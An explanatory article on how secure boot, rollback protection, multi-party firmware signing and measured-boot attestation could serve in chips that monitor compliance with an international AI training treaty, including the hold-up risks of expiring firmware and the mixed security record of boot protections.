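# Secure boot and measured boot in AI treaty monitoring chips: preventing violations or detecting them

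## Monitoring chips, firmware and the parties to an AI treaty

Secure boot allows a computer chip to run only code with an approved signature when it starts. Measured boot allows any code to run but keeps a protected record of it that others can check. Phones, laptops and servers have used both methods for years. AI governance researchers now propose them for a harder task, in chips that would let rival states check each other's compliance with an international agreement on AI.

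Suppose two such states agree to declare every large training run. Training produces an AI model, and for the most capable models it occupies thousands of specialised processors (AI chips, or accelerators) for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines "large-scale" as roughly that level. An agreement could instead name a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as a quantity of computation above which a violation becomes possible. Negotiators could express the threshold in total operations or in operations per second.

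One of the states now declares that 20,000 chips in a named data centre spent three months training a particular model. Its rival wants to know whether the chips did that and whether the model meets the agreed rules. It also wants to detect any large computation that the declaration left out, whether on those chips or in a secret data centre.

Chips in the declared data centre can supply evidence on most of this. A component inside or beside each AI chip might log the AI chip's computations, traffic with other machines or power use, and sign the log so that the rival can tell where it came from. A monitoring chip is a chip that produces such a signed log or directly enforces the treaty's rules. For secret data centres, the rival relies mostly on other methods, such as tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, satellite images and espionage.

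Human inspectors could in principle do the same work, but they would see the model and the code, which are among the most valuable secrets either state has. A neutral inspector who reported only the verdict would solve this problem. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) doubt that the major powers could find or create a neutral inspector they all trust, and propose using hardware instead.

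### The parties and what each of them fears

The host state, which much of the technical literature calls the Prover, is the state on whose territory the monitored chips operate. The verifier is the rival state or international body that checks compliance. In an agreement between two equals, each state is both host and verifier, so a state that demands a power over the other's chips also grants that power over its own.

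Because the host state and the verifier distrust each other, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, set two requirements for a device that monitors a data centre's network traffic. The host state must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in that traffic, since it could use this to send out the results of undeclared work. The verifier must not be able to extract the host's proprietary information through the device. Baker and colleagues add that the host state would also worry about sabotage, because a monitoring device with a hidden function could damage the data centre as well as spy on it.

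The operator is the company or agency that runs the data centre. It may be a private firm with its own reasons not to comply fully, and its government may not know. The verifier therefore has to consider whether the operator, the government or both are responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could help to distinguish these cases, because a host state can reasonably expect to notice a breach on its own territory before outsiders do. A government that reports its own company looks less complicit than one that stays silent.

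The chip vendor is the company that designs the chip. Baker and colleagues note that in typical implementations of secure boot, the vendor also approves the firmware. This is normal in commerce but a problem for a treaty, because the vendor's home government could influence what it approves. China would have reason to fear a back door if an American company designed the chips in a Chinese data centre, while the United States would have reason to fear that a Chinese vendor would approve whatever firmware its government asked for. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the vendor's approval key and let a chosen verifier approve firmware instead. That would address the verifier's worry about the vendor, but a rival of the host state would then control which code is approved for the host state's chips.

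One company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Neither side can easily confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check this, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

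### Firmware, hashes, signatures and the root of trust

Firmware is the low-level code that starts a chip and controls what it can do. When a server powers up, for instance, firmware on each AI chip prepares the memory and sets the clock speed before any training program can begin. An accelerator usually has several components with their own firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that these components come from several manufacturers.

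A cryptographic hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Even the smallest change to the file produces an unrelated hash. Under SHA-256, a common formula, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file, or to recover a large, unpredictable file from its hash.

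Hashes suit parties who distrust each other, because a party can use a hash to commit to data without revealing it. In the scheme of Cankaya and colleagues, devices on the data centre's external connections hash all traffic and send the verifier only the hashes, while the host state stores the original data. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the host state must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking, not to the verifier. If the host state misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random picks would have about a 96% chance of exposing it.

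A digital signature shows who approved a piece of data. The signer uses a private key to create signatures and publishes a matching public key, which can only check them. For example, a vendor might sign a new firmware file. A chip that stores the vendor's public key can then confirm that the file came from the vendor and has not been altered since. The signature does not show whether the code does what the vendor claims or is free of bugs. Monitoring chips also need to sign the reports they send, so each chip holds its own private key. Anyone who extracted that key could forge the chip's reports.

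The root of trust is the small part of a chip, fixed at manufacture, on which every later check depends. Each piece of code checks the next, but no earlier code exists to check the first. A typical root of trust is a short start-up program in read-only memory, together with a public key that the manufacturer writes permanently into the silicon. Because it is permanent, attackers cannot rewrite it, but the vendor cannot repair it either, so a serious flaw could mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. Petrie and colleagues want the designs of their monitoring hardware to be open source, so that every party can examine them before relying on them.

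The H100 also shows why monitoring depends so heavily on firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the chip already contains counters for its arithmetic operations, memory accesses, network bandwidth and power consumption. But these counters are read through firmware, and they exist for debugging, where nobody expects the chip's owner to cheat. An operator who managed to load altered firmware could make the chip report half the true count. The chip's private key would still sign the report, so the verifier would receive a false number with a valid signature. Ansari considers such repurposed counters the weakest of three designs for metering computation when the operator is hostile.

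The verifier needs assurance about the firmware before it can rely on anything else the chip reports, so Baker and colleagues treat secure boot as a prerequisite for verification by AI chips themselves. But secure boot is far from sufficient. Even with perfect firmware, an operator might open the device or feed false readings to a sensor, and a manufacturer might have hidden an extra circuit in the silicon.

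### The AI chip and the separate monitoring device

Discussions of "the monitoring chip" often run together two objects whose firmware leads very different lives.

The first is the AI chip itself. Built-in verification features give the closest view of what the chip computes, but the same chip must then serve both AI computing and treaty monitoring. Operators have ordinary reasons to change an AI chip's firmware, such as closing a security hole, stopping crashes, gaining speed or supporting new software. A large operator will usually install an update in stages, so several versions run side by side for a while. The firmware that would produce treaty evidence may also have to share a processor with other functions. Baker and colleagues observe that leading AI chips lack a region reserved for security functions, and that Nvidia's chips use a broader-purpose system processor.

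The second is a separate device used only for monitoring, such as a network tap, a power meter or the "guarantee processor" that Petrie and colleagues propose. The guarantee processor would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and have access to all the data and instructions passing between that chip and the outside world. The operator earns nothing from new firmware on such a device, because the device trains no models and making it faster would not give the operator more computing time to sell.

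This firmware would still change from time to time. Petrie and colleagues suggest compulsory updates, perhaps every three months. The guarantee processor would block the AI chip if the operator failed to install one. Petrie and Aarne would let the device accept an update only after enough parties, named in advance, had authorised it. The treaty's parties would then know what was coming and when, which is rarely the case with a vendor's routine patches for a commercial product.

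A manufacturer could build the guarantee processor into the same piece of silicon as the AI chip, but the processor would still have its own firmware and narrow purpose, so physical position is a poor way to tell the two apart. Building it in gives better security but takes longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with integrated monitoring would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the time a manufacturer begins work, to displace the others in frontier development. Devices attached to existing chips could arrive sooner, though an operator may find them easier to disconnect.

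When a verifier finds unexpected firmware on an AI chip, the most likely explanation is innocent, such as an early or late update or a replacement part. Unexpected firmware on a dedicated monitoring device has fewer innocent explanations, so the verifier has more reason to ask questions about it.

A monitoring system can be designed to depend less on any one device. Cankaya and colleagues use passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, to give the host state its own copy of every hash sent to the verifier. The host can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving, whatever firmware the sending device runs. The two sides then do not have to trust the same processor. But each side still relies on some of the processors, and the integrity of their firmware matters as much as before.

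### The position in December 2026

No treaty of this kind exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). In late November a further understanding between the two presidents was reported, but neither side had explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither article mentions a limit on training or a right to monitor the other side's chips.

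Others have pressed for something firmer. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The count had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) quoted the text a few days later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails, which Britain hopes to turn into a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. One of the four is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks" (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). This is a call for verification in a broad sense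 and doesn't specify a method.

The hardware is mostly at the research and prototype stage. Current AI chips do have forms of secure boot, but Baker and colleagues expect the security features of current and next-generation chips to fall short against a determined state. Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones most needed for treaty verification are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that metering inside the AI chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

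Experts disagree about how far this can go. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for hardware that would satisfy rival states, and they range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, is among the more optimistic. It finds that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Such optimism is more plausible for the narrow, purpose-built devices the report describes than for new security features inside the AI chips themselves.

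Anyone who builds either kind of monitoring chip has to decide whether the chip should refuse to run unapproved firmware at startup, or run it and report that it did.

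## Secure boot: refusing to run unapproved firmware

*Secure Boot* (O'Donoghue, 2025) lists three basic requirements for secure boot. The system must run only software that the equipment maker has authorised, detect any unauthorised change to that software, and be able to prevent a return to an older version after an update. O'Donoghue, an engineer at the chip company Qualcomm, calls this surprisingly hard even for a single system.

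### One start-up, two firmware files

Suppose a dedicated monitoring device counts an AI chip's operations. Its approved firmware is version 7, and it accepts nothing older than version 6. The operator has made a copy of version 7, altered by only a few bytes, that reports half the true count.

When the power comes on, a short program in read-only memory runs before anything else. Google's Titan security chip, for example, holds the whole machine in reset while it checks its own firmware and then the machine's, according to *Securing the Boot Process*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*. If the machine were not held in reset, unchecked code could run before the check finished.

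The read-only program needs a record of which public key to trust. Many chips store this record in fuses, tiny elements that a manufacturer can permanently set. To save space, the fuses usually hold a hash of the key, and the firmware file supplies the key itself. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, has 384 fuses for this hash, according to documentation from the CHIPS Alliance, the industry group behind it.

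The read-only program hashes the key in the file and compares the result with the value stored in the fuses. Both of the operator's files contain the vendor's genuine key, so both pass. They also pass the version check, since version 7 is above the minimum. The program then hashes the code and checks the signature against that hash. The approved file passes and starts to run. The altered file's changed bytes produce a different hash, which doesn't match the signature, so the device rejects the file.

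Signing the altered file with a new key would not help the operator, because the new key's hash would not match the hash stored in the fuses. Loading version 5, a genuine release with a known bug, would also fail because its version number is too low, even though its signature is still valid.

Once the approved firmware is running, it checks the next piece of code in the same way. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the details vary between designs. Caliptra's read-only code checks one signed list that covers both later stages. In OpenTitan, an open-source design that ships in Chromebooks, the read-only code uses the chip maker's key to check the first replaceable stage, which then checks the owner's firmware. In either design, a flaw in an early stage can undo the protection of everything after it.

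Designers also have to choose what happens after a failed check. Intel's Boot Guard protects the start-up firmware of PCs and servers. *Securing the Boot Process* warns that, under Boot Guard, an attempt to start with wrongly signed firmware would leave the circuit board unusable. Other designs allow recovery. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Specification* provides for a fallback copy of the firmware, and Apple required that a Mac with its T2 security chip could always return to a known good state.

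A corrupted download fails the secure boot check just as a forgery does, so a chip that simply halts will sometimes penalise an innocent operator. A monitoring device that falls back to an earlier approved version can keep producing evidence. The fallback copy must also meet the minimum version, or an operator could trigger a failure on purpose to bring back bugs that later versions fixed.

### Old versions and stolen keys

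A vendor's signature on firmware stays valid even after someone finds a serious hole in the code. Chips therefore need rollback protection to block older versions. Petrie and Aarne describe this as comparing the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory that can increase but never decrease.

Caliptra has 128 fuses for this value. If each increase uses one fuse, the vendor can raise the minimum 128 times over the life of the chip. Rollback protection also prevents operators from going back to the earlier version if a new one crashes their machines. The CHIPS Alliance documentation lists a single fuse that turns this protection off, so a verifier would need to know how the manufacturer had set it.

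A stolen signing key is a worse problem than an old bug, because the thief can sign new malicious firmware that passes every check. The remedy is to revoke the key, so that the chip stops trusting it. Caliptra chips leave the factory with several approved keys, and further fuses can cancel them one at a time. An earlier specification from the CHIPS Alliance provides for four keys of one type and 32 of another. The Open Compute Project, which writes shared standards for data-centre hardware, requires every secure boot design to support revoking or replacing keys.

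Revoking a key invalidates everything that key signed, including good firmware, so the vendor first has to re-sign the good versions and get them to every customer. If only one signed file is bad, a deny list is less disruptive, though it blocks the file only if someone has added it. UEFI Secure Boot, the version on most PCs, keeps such a list of hashes and signatures, and the machine must reject any file that matches an entry, even if the file's signature is otherwise valid.

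### What the check guarantees

Secure boot guarantees only that the firmware a chip runs at each start-up was signed by the holder of an unrevoked key and is no older than the minimum allowed version. The guarantee holds only if the chip's read-only code works as designed and the check is switched on.

Secure boot checks the firmware at start-up, but treaty monitoring needs the right firmware to be present all the time. An AI chip may run for weeks between restarts, and an attacker who takes control of the approved firmware in that period does not have to pass the check. Baker and colleagues list several ways to cover this gap, including a hardware counter that advances whenever the device runs without properly signed firmware, and a power meter outside the chip that can show whether the chip has been running continuously.

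A valid signature doesn't prove that the code is sound, so users have to judge the firmware for themselves. *Securing the Boot Process* points out that they can't do so if the vendor keeps the source code secret.

Confirming that the check is switched on is harder than it sounds. Matthew Garrett, a security developer, explains in *Roots of Trust are difficult* (2023) that chip makers generally ship processors with the check off, because each computer maker uses its own signing key and developers need to run unsigned code. The computer maker is supposed to turn the check on later. Baker and colleagues add that hardware often lets the owner disable secure boot. A firmware update could probably remove this option, but vendors who tried this left flaws that others exploited.

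If the verifier queries the running system to find out whether the check is on, a compromised system can falsely report that it is. The processor may hold an accurate record of its own settings, but the query and the reply both pass through software that the attacker controls. Garrett concludes that secure boot alone cannot solve this problem.

In Garrett's solution, the root of trust itself supplies the proof. Before any changeable code runs, it has to record whether the check is on and which signing key the check uses. The record needs to include the key because an attacker could swap in another processor that has the check on but trusts the attacker's key. The hardware can later sign this record for an outsider. This is called attestation and is part of measured boot.

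In 2023 Garrett judged from public documents that Intel's Boot Guard met these conditions, but found no evidence that AMD's equivalent did. Garrett knew of no general-purpose chip outside the PC and server family that met them. On AI chips, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examines the secure mode of Nvidia's data-centre processors and finds that they use secure boot anchored in a separate security controller, but that the exact start-up sequence is hidden inside the hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would require AI accelerators both to check their firmware and to store measurements that a remote party can verify.

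A company protecting its own servers can accept this gap because it set up the machines and can inspect them. A verifier in another country did not set them up and may suspect the people who did. Even if secure boot blocked all of the operator's altered firmware, the verifier cannot know this without further evidence.

### Who holds the signing key

Secure boot gives control of a chip to whoever holds the signing key, normally the vendor. Some security specialists object to this. Garrett thinks it is generally very bad to sell devices whose owners cannot decide what to trust, and *Securing the Boot Process* argues that the hardware's owner has a right to control its firmware too.

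Treaty monitoring reverses this principle because the owner is the suspected party. If the operator could approve firmware for the monitoring device, the altered version 7 would count as legitimate. But the host state, which fears spying and sabotage, still has a strong interest in what the device runs.

Baker and colleagues suggest handing firmware approval to a verifier by revoking the vendor's key, but revocation only removes authority. To gain authority, the verifier needs a key that is already in the chip or that the chip can accept later. In Caliptra, the fuses hold a hash of the vendor's whole set of keys, so nobody can add a key to that set after manufacture. A manufacturer building chips for a treaty could include the verifier's key from the start. Handing over control has commercial precedents. OpenTitan allows a device to change owner, and the Open Compute Project gives the example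 of customer keys that invalidate a supplier's.

Baker and colleagues warn that generating keys securely is difficult when nobody trusts the designer or manufacturer. A company that generated a private key for someone else could keep a copy and use it to sign firmware later.

A treaty could require both the verifier and the host state to sign the same firmware file, so that neither side has sole control. At Hot Chips (2023), a conference on chip design, Caliptra's developers presented a similar arrangement in which the vendor writes the firmware and the owner authorises it. With both signatures required, the verifier could not install spyware without the host's consent, and the host could not install firmware that miscounts. But either side could delay an urgent security fix, and adding more parties would make this problem worse.

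### Approval by several states

Aarne and Petrie (2025) work through the options for a larger group in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, with the guarantee processor in mind. The agreed rules would be part of that processor's firmware, so deciding who may sign an update also means deciding who may change the rules.

The basic scheme requires every member of a small group of approvers to sign each update. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and the factory would put their public keys into each device during assembly. Any approver could veto a change, so no state or faction could use the system for its own political ends.

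Requiring unanimity makes restrictions harder to add, because even the most risk-tolerant member must agree, and a larger group will usually include someone more tolerant of risk. It also slows decisions, which is a problem when AI develops quickly. Smaller states might see little reason to join a system run by the great powers, so Aarne and Petrie suggest letting smaller states act together as one approver.

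The alternative is a supermajority, where an update needs *k* votes out of *n*. States could have different numbers of votes, and even a large multinational company might negotiate a vote. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, a state would need four votes to block an update, because if it had only three, the others would still have seven. In general, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block an update, one more than Aarne and Petrie give.

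A state without a blocking share would have reason to worry that the others could approve rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by that state, perhaps to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand enough votes for a veto, which would make the system work much like the unanimous one. They also note a case for supermajorities, since the power to overrule one state could prevent a dangerous concentration of power. A state might accept supermajority rule if it did not know whether it would later be in the majority or the minority.

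Petrie and Aarne mention that different kinds of update could need different approvers. A treaty could let a small technical group sign security fixes but require all parties to sign rule changes. However, a chip cannot use the signature to distinguish a fix from a rule change, and a file labelled as a fix could contain both. The other parties would still have to read the code in time to object before installation.

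### Expiring firmware and the hold-up problem

Approving a new rule achieves little if operators can keep running the old firmware. To force updates, Aarne and Petrie would give each firmware version an expiry date, which the device would enforce with its own clock. The earliest versions might last only a month, so that the parties could fix bugs quickly.

The expiry date lets any approving state stop every chip in the system when the existing firmware expires, by refusing to sign its replacement. Without an expiry date, the same refusal would leave the existing rules in place.

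In a hypothetical case, three blocs, A, B and C, must all sign each update. The current firmware expires on 31 March. In early March, A announces it will sign the next version only if B and C give it access to a new chip design. If they refuse, every monitored AI chip in all three blocs locks at the end of the month.

If A refused to sign, its own chips would lock too, so B and C might not give in to the threat. But if A had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, it could refuse to sign and shut down its rivals' chips while its own data centres kept running. Aarne and Petrie consider this case particularly dangerous. A might also be willing to carry out the threat if it had plenty of older, unmonitored chips or depended less on AI than the others did.

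To reduce this power, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers extend the life of the existing firmware. If one signature were enough, B could keep everyone's chips running whatever A did. But any bloc could then cheat. For example, after all three had agreed on stricter rules, A could secretly sign an extension of the old firmware and use it in some of its data centres. The devices there could not detect that a newer version existed.

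| Signatures needed for an extension | Blocs needed to block it | Blocs needed to extend old firmware secretly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to four, so a rule that makes blocking harder makes secret extensions easier by the same amount. A two-of-three rule looks like the best compromise, but it still allows A and B to make demands of C. If they withheld an extension, their own chips would stop too, unless the system allowed extensions for particular devices. This is technically possible, since Apple's T2 design already required each software authorisation to be specific to one machine. The parties would therefore have good reason to insist that an extension apply to every device or to none.

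With nine approvers and a threshold of five, it would take five approvers to block an extension or to make one secretly. Both abuses become harder as the group grows, but so does getting every approver to agree on new rules.

Aarne and Petrie also propose two technical defences against secret extensions. In the first, chips would report which version they are running, through attestation, and rollback protection would stop them from returning to the old version after installing the new one. A state could still move some of its chips to a secret data centre and claim that they had gone missing in transit. The second defence would keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor, which would number every signature and would not produce conflicting ones. They leave the details to future research.

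Another way to lower the stakes is to have devices fall back to a baseline ruleset at expiry instead of locking. The baseline would always permit some computation, such as any work on a sufficiently small scale. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. If it covered most uses other than AI research and development, A's refusal to sign in March would stop frontier research but leave hospitals and banks with their AI services. However, Aarne and Petrie expect such a baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions, and they think major states would still not accept an indefinite halt to their frontier research.

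Some people might welcome the hold-up power. Aarne and Petrie note that a universal veto would ensure that AI development continued only with the consent of all major parties, which could be defensible if the risks are global. That argument is easier to accept for chips used in research than for chips that run critical services.

Instead of forcing old firmware to expire, the parties could leave operators to install updates, require them to report the version on each device, and threaten retaliation against anyone who fell behind. Nobody could then shut down a rival's chips by withholding a signature. But without rollback protection, an operator could report the new version and then return to the old one. Rollback protection would prevent this, but a state could still delay its own update until the others had installed theirs and were unable to go back. For a while it would be the only one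 able to break the new rules. Frequent reports would make both tricks harder, because both depend on timing.

Operating licences raise a similar hold-up problem even when the firmware doesn't change. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a system in which a regulator issues licences and AI chips stop working when their licences expire. Petrie estimated that existing chips might support this within a year if they had firmware verification, rollback protection and secure permanent memory, although the system would remain open to physical attack. To limit abuse in an international setting, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence signed by any one of several major states. All of those states would then have to agree before anyone's chips shut down, but a single friendly state could keep a violator's chips running.

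### The security record

All these arrangements assume that the signature check works. Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security features as mixed at best. Apple, SpaceX, Nvidia and makers of Android phones have had secure boot failures. In several cases, individual researchers with small budgets defeated the protections of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and hardware root-of-trust technologies.

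Commercial incentives explain part of this. Hardware security experts told Baker and colleagues in interviews that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products and are reluctant to give up performance for security. When the report appeared in 2025, Nvidia had no programme to reward outsiders for finding flaws. Companies with such programmes seldom offered more than $100,000, even for the most serious flaws. A state trying to evade an AI treaty could spend far more.

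The same report described improvement in some products, notably the iPhone. Public methods for bypassing its protections by then worked only on phones without recent updates. In June 2026, however, researchers disclosed a flaw in the read-only boot code of Apple's A12 and A13 chips (Mascellino, *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, 2026). It affects phones running Apple's latest software (TechSpot, *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years*, 2026). Apple introduced the two chips in 2018 and 2019, so the flaw had existed for years before the public learned of it. Kaspersky, a security company, found another flaw of this kind in several series of Qualcomm chips, told Qualcomm in March 2025, and presented the results in 2026.

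Other failures came from poor record-keeping. In 2026 the security company ESET found 11 old start-up programs that anyone could use to defeat Secure Boot on PCs that trusted a particular Microsoft certificate (ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*). The programs had known defects, but Microsoft's signatures on them were still valid. ESET reported them in February, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June. According to a news article quoted in Schneier's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026), Secure Boot had been trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years.

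The expiry of Microsoft's signing certificate would not have solved the problem. ESET warns that PCs go on accepting programs signed under an expired certificate until someone revokes each program individually (The Hacker News, 2026). Treaty negotiators could easily wrongly assume that an expiry date in a document affects the chip. Expiry works in Aarne and Petrie's scheme only because the device has a clock and enforces the date.

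Similar cases keep appearing, in which the signature check works correctly but flaws in the approved code allow secure boot to be bypassed. The CERT Coordination Center's *A Vulnerability in UEFI Applications allows for secure boot bypass* (2025) describes flawed programs signed under Microsoft's authority. A year later, the centre reported several more signed programs that also allowed a bypass and advised administrators to revoke them (*Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass*, 2026).

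Secure boot is harder on PCs than on dedicated monitoring devices because PCs have to accept programs from many companies. A monitoring device might have one firmware file and a handful of past versions, which should be manageable to track. The evidence from PCs is therefore more worrying for AI chips, which have many components and frequent updates, than for dedicated monitoring devices.

Small, open designs still contain mistakes. MacDonald and colleagues built a system of AI agents that searches for flaws in root-of-trust code and tried it on Caliptra, OpenTitan and a third open-source project. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of its findings as previously unknown security bugs. Some were missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with a further capability, such as physical access, and a bug could be counted without anyone having shown a working attack on a real device.

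Open designs allow this kind of search before manufacture, which is a reason to use them in treaty hardware, but attackers can run the same search. Finding no bugs would also be weak evidence that a design has none. In a test on 34 known Caliptra bugs, the system found 10 with one AI model and 17 with a stronger one. If one state found a serious flaw and kept it secret, it could evade the rules while everyone else's chips still enforced them.

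Vendors can often fix a flaw in firmware that loads later in the boot process by signing a new version and raising the minimum version the chip will accept. They cannot fix read-only boot code this way, because the manufacturer builds it into the chip's physical structure and it runs before any updated firmware loads.

MacDonald and colleagues conclude that developers have to find such flaws before release. If they miss one, the treaty's parties can replace the hardware, stop using it for sensitive work or rely on other forms of verification. Replacing a network tap or a separate guarantee processor would be inconvenient. If the flaw is in the AI chips themselves, the parties may have to choose between replacing millions of expensive processors and continuing to rely on a check they know someone can defeat.

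## Measured boot: recording what ran and proving it to others

If the dedicated monitoring device used only measured boot, it would run the operator's altered version 7, but it would first hash the file and add the hash to a record that the operator cannot edit. The verifier could then ask for the record and learn that the device had loaded something other than the approved firmware.

### How the record builds up

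On PCs and servers, a small security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) usually holds the record in a set of registers. Software cannot write a value of its own choosing into these registers. It can only extend a register, which means mixing a new hash into the value already there. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of an open-source firmware project, gives the formula:

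new value = H(old value || H(component))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two values end to end. At power-on the register holds a fixed starting value, usually zero. The read-only code hashes the first replaceable component, extends the register with the result, and only then starts that component. The component then does the same for the next one. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an attestation architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), stresses that a component must not be able to alter the record about itself. The order of steps helps prevent this, because each component's hash is in the register before its first instruction runs.

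Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so suppose a toy version of the formula multiplies the old value by 7, adds a number that stands for the component, and keeps the last three digits. The device loads a start-up program (12), the monitoring firmware (45) and a settings file (78). The altered firmware has the number 46.

| Start-up | After 1st component | After 2nd | After 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
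| Approved firmware, approved order | 12 | 129 | 981 |
| Altered firmware, approved order | 12 | 130 | 988 |
| Approved firmware, settings file loaded before it | 12 | 162 | 179 |

Changing one component or swapping two of them changes the final value. Once the altered firmware is running, the operator would want to move the register back from 130 to 129 before the device measures the settings file. In the toy version, measuring an extra file with the number 219 would do this, because 130 × 7 + 219 = 1,129. With SHA-256, the operator would need to find a file that produces one exact value out of 2²⁵⁶, which is not practical. Restarting the device resets the register, but it also returns control to the read-only code, which measures the altered firmware again if it is still there.

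The final value shows that something changed but not what. The device therefore keeps an event log, a list of every component it measured and the hash of each. The log sits in ordinary memory, where the operator may be able to edit it. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* quotes a description of such logs as "not trusted on their own" and explains that the register is used to validate them. In the toy example, if an operator changed 46 to 45 in the log, the verifier would repeat the calculation from the edited log and get 981, which would not match the 988 in the register.

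Designers have to decide what goes into the record. TianoCore leaves out anything that varies from one start-up to the next, such as the clock, the fan speed and the number of restarts, because it would change the final value every time. The record does include security settings, and on PCs one register covers whether secure boot is on, which keys it trusts and whether a debugging mode is active. Garrett wanted the root of trust to supply this information, since a running system can misreport it.

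Anything the device does not measure is a possible loophole. If a setting made the monitoring firmware count only every second operation, and the device did not measure that setting, the operator could halve the count while running approved code. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) writes that such gaps are perhaps the most likely way for this kind of system to fail. The post cites an audit of a private AI service at WhatsApp, in which the security company Trail of Bits heavily emphasized incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities.

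### Sending the record to a verifier

Another state has little use for the record unless it can tell that the record came from the right device and is recent. Attestation establishes both. The verifier sends the device a random number it has never used before. The device signs the register's value together with that number, using a private key that never leaves the chip, and returns the signed result with the event log.

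The verifier checks that the signature belongs to a genuine device and that the random number is the one it sent. Without the random number, an operator could record one good answer and replay it for years. The verifier then recalculates the register's value from the log and compares each hash in the log with the reference value for that component.

The random number proves only that the device signed the statement after receiving the number. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in the statement may be much older. A device that has been running since January will sign January's hashes in June. A device with a trustworthy clock could sign a timestamp instead, but a random number lets the verifier rely on its own clock.

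*RFC 9334* divides attestation between several roles. The attester is the device that produces the evidence. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that devices of this type measure and sign correctly. A reference value provider supplies the approved hashes. The verifier compares the evidence with those hashes, and a relying party acts on the result, for example by refusing to send secret data to a machine that failed. The architecture allows one party to hold more than one role, and in a treaty the rival state or international body would usually be both verifier and relying party.

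Attestation also gives information away. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who learns that a device runs a weak version of its firmware can target attacks better. A host state that reports the firmware on every AI chip gives its rival a list of machines with known vulnerabilities. The list would be much less revealing if it covered only dedicated monitoring devices, which process none of the host's models.

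### How data-centre GPUs attest today

Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips, already support attestation as part of a feature called confidential computing. The feature has a commercial purpose, which is to let a company that rents a GPU in someone else's data centre check the machine before loading secret data.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs the process on the H100. During manufacture, each GPU receives a unique secret key in its fuses, and Nvidia issues a certificate for it. At start-up, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports. The customer's software first verifies a chain of five certificates leading back to Nvidia and checks with an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked.

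The software then requests the report, which has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The software compares these hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes in signed files. If they all match, the customer can allow the GPU to start work.

Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes two ways to make this comparison. Customers can run the checking software themselves or send the evidence to Nvidia's remote service, which returns a signed verdict. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the verdict covers the hashes, the firmware version, and whether secure boot and the debugging functions are on.

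| Role | Rented GPU today | Treaty monitoring device |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The GPU | The monitoring device |
| Endorser | Nvidia | A manufacturer that both sides have inspected |
| Reference value provider | Nvidia | The host state and the verifier together |
| Verifier | Nvidia's service, or software run by the customer | The rival state or an international body |
| Relying party | The customer | The parties to the treaty |

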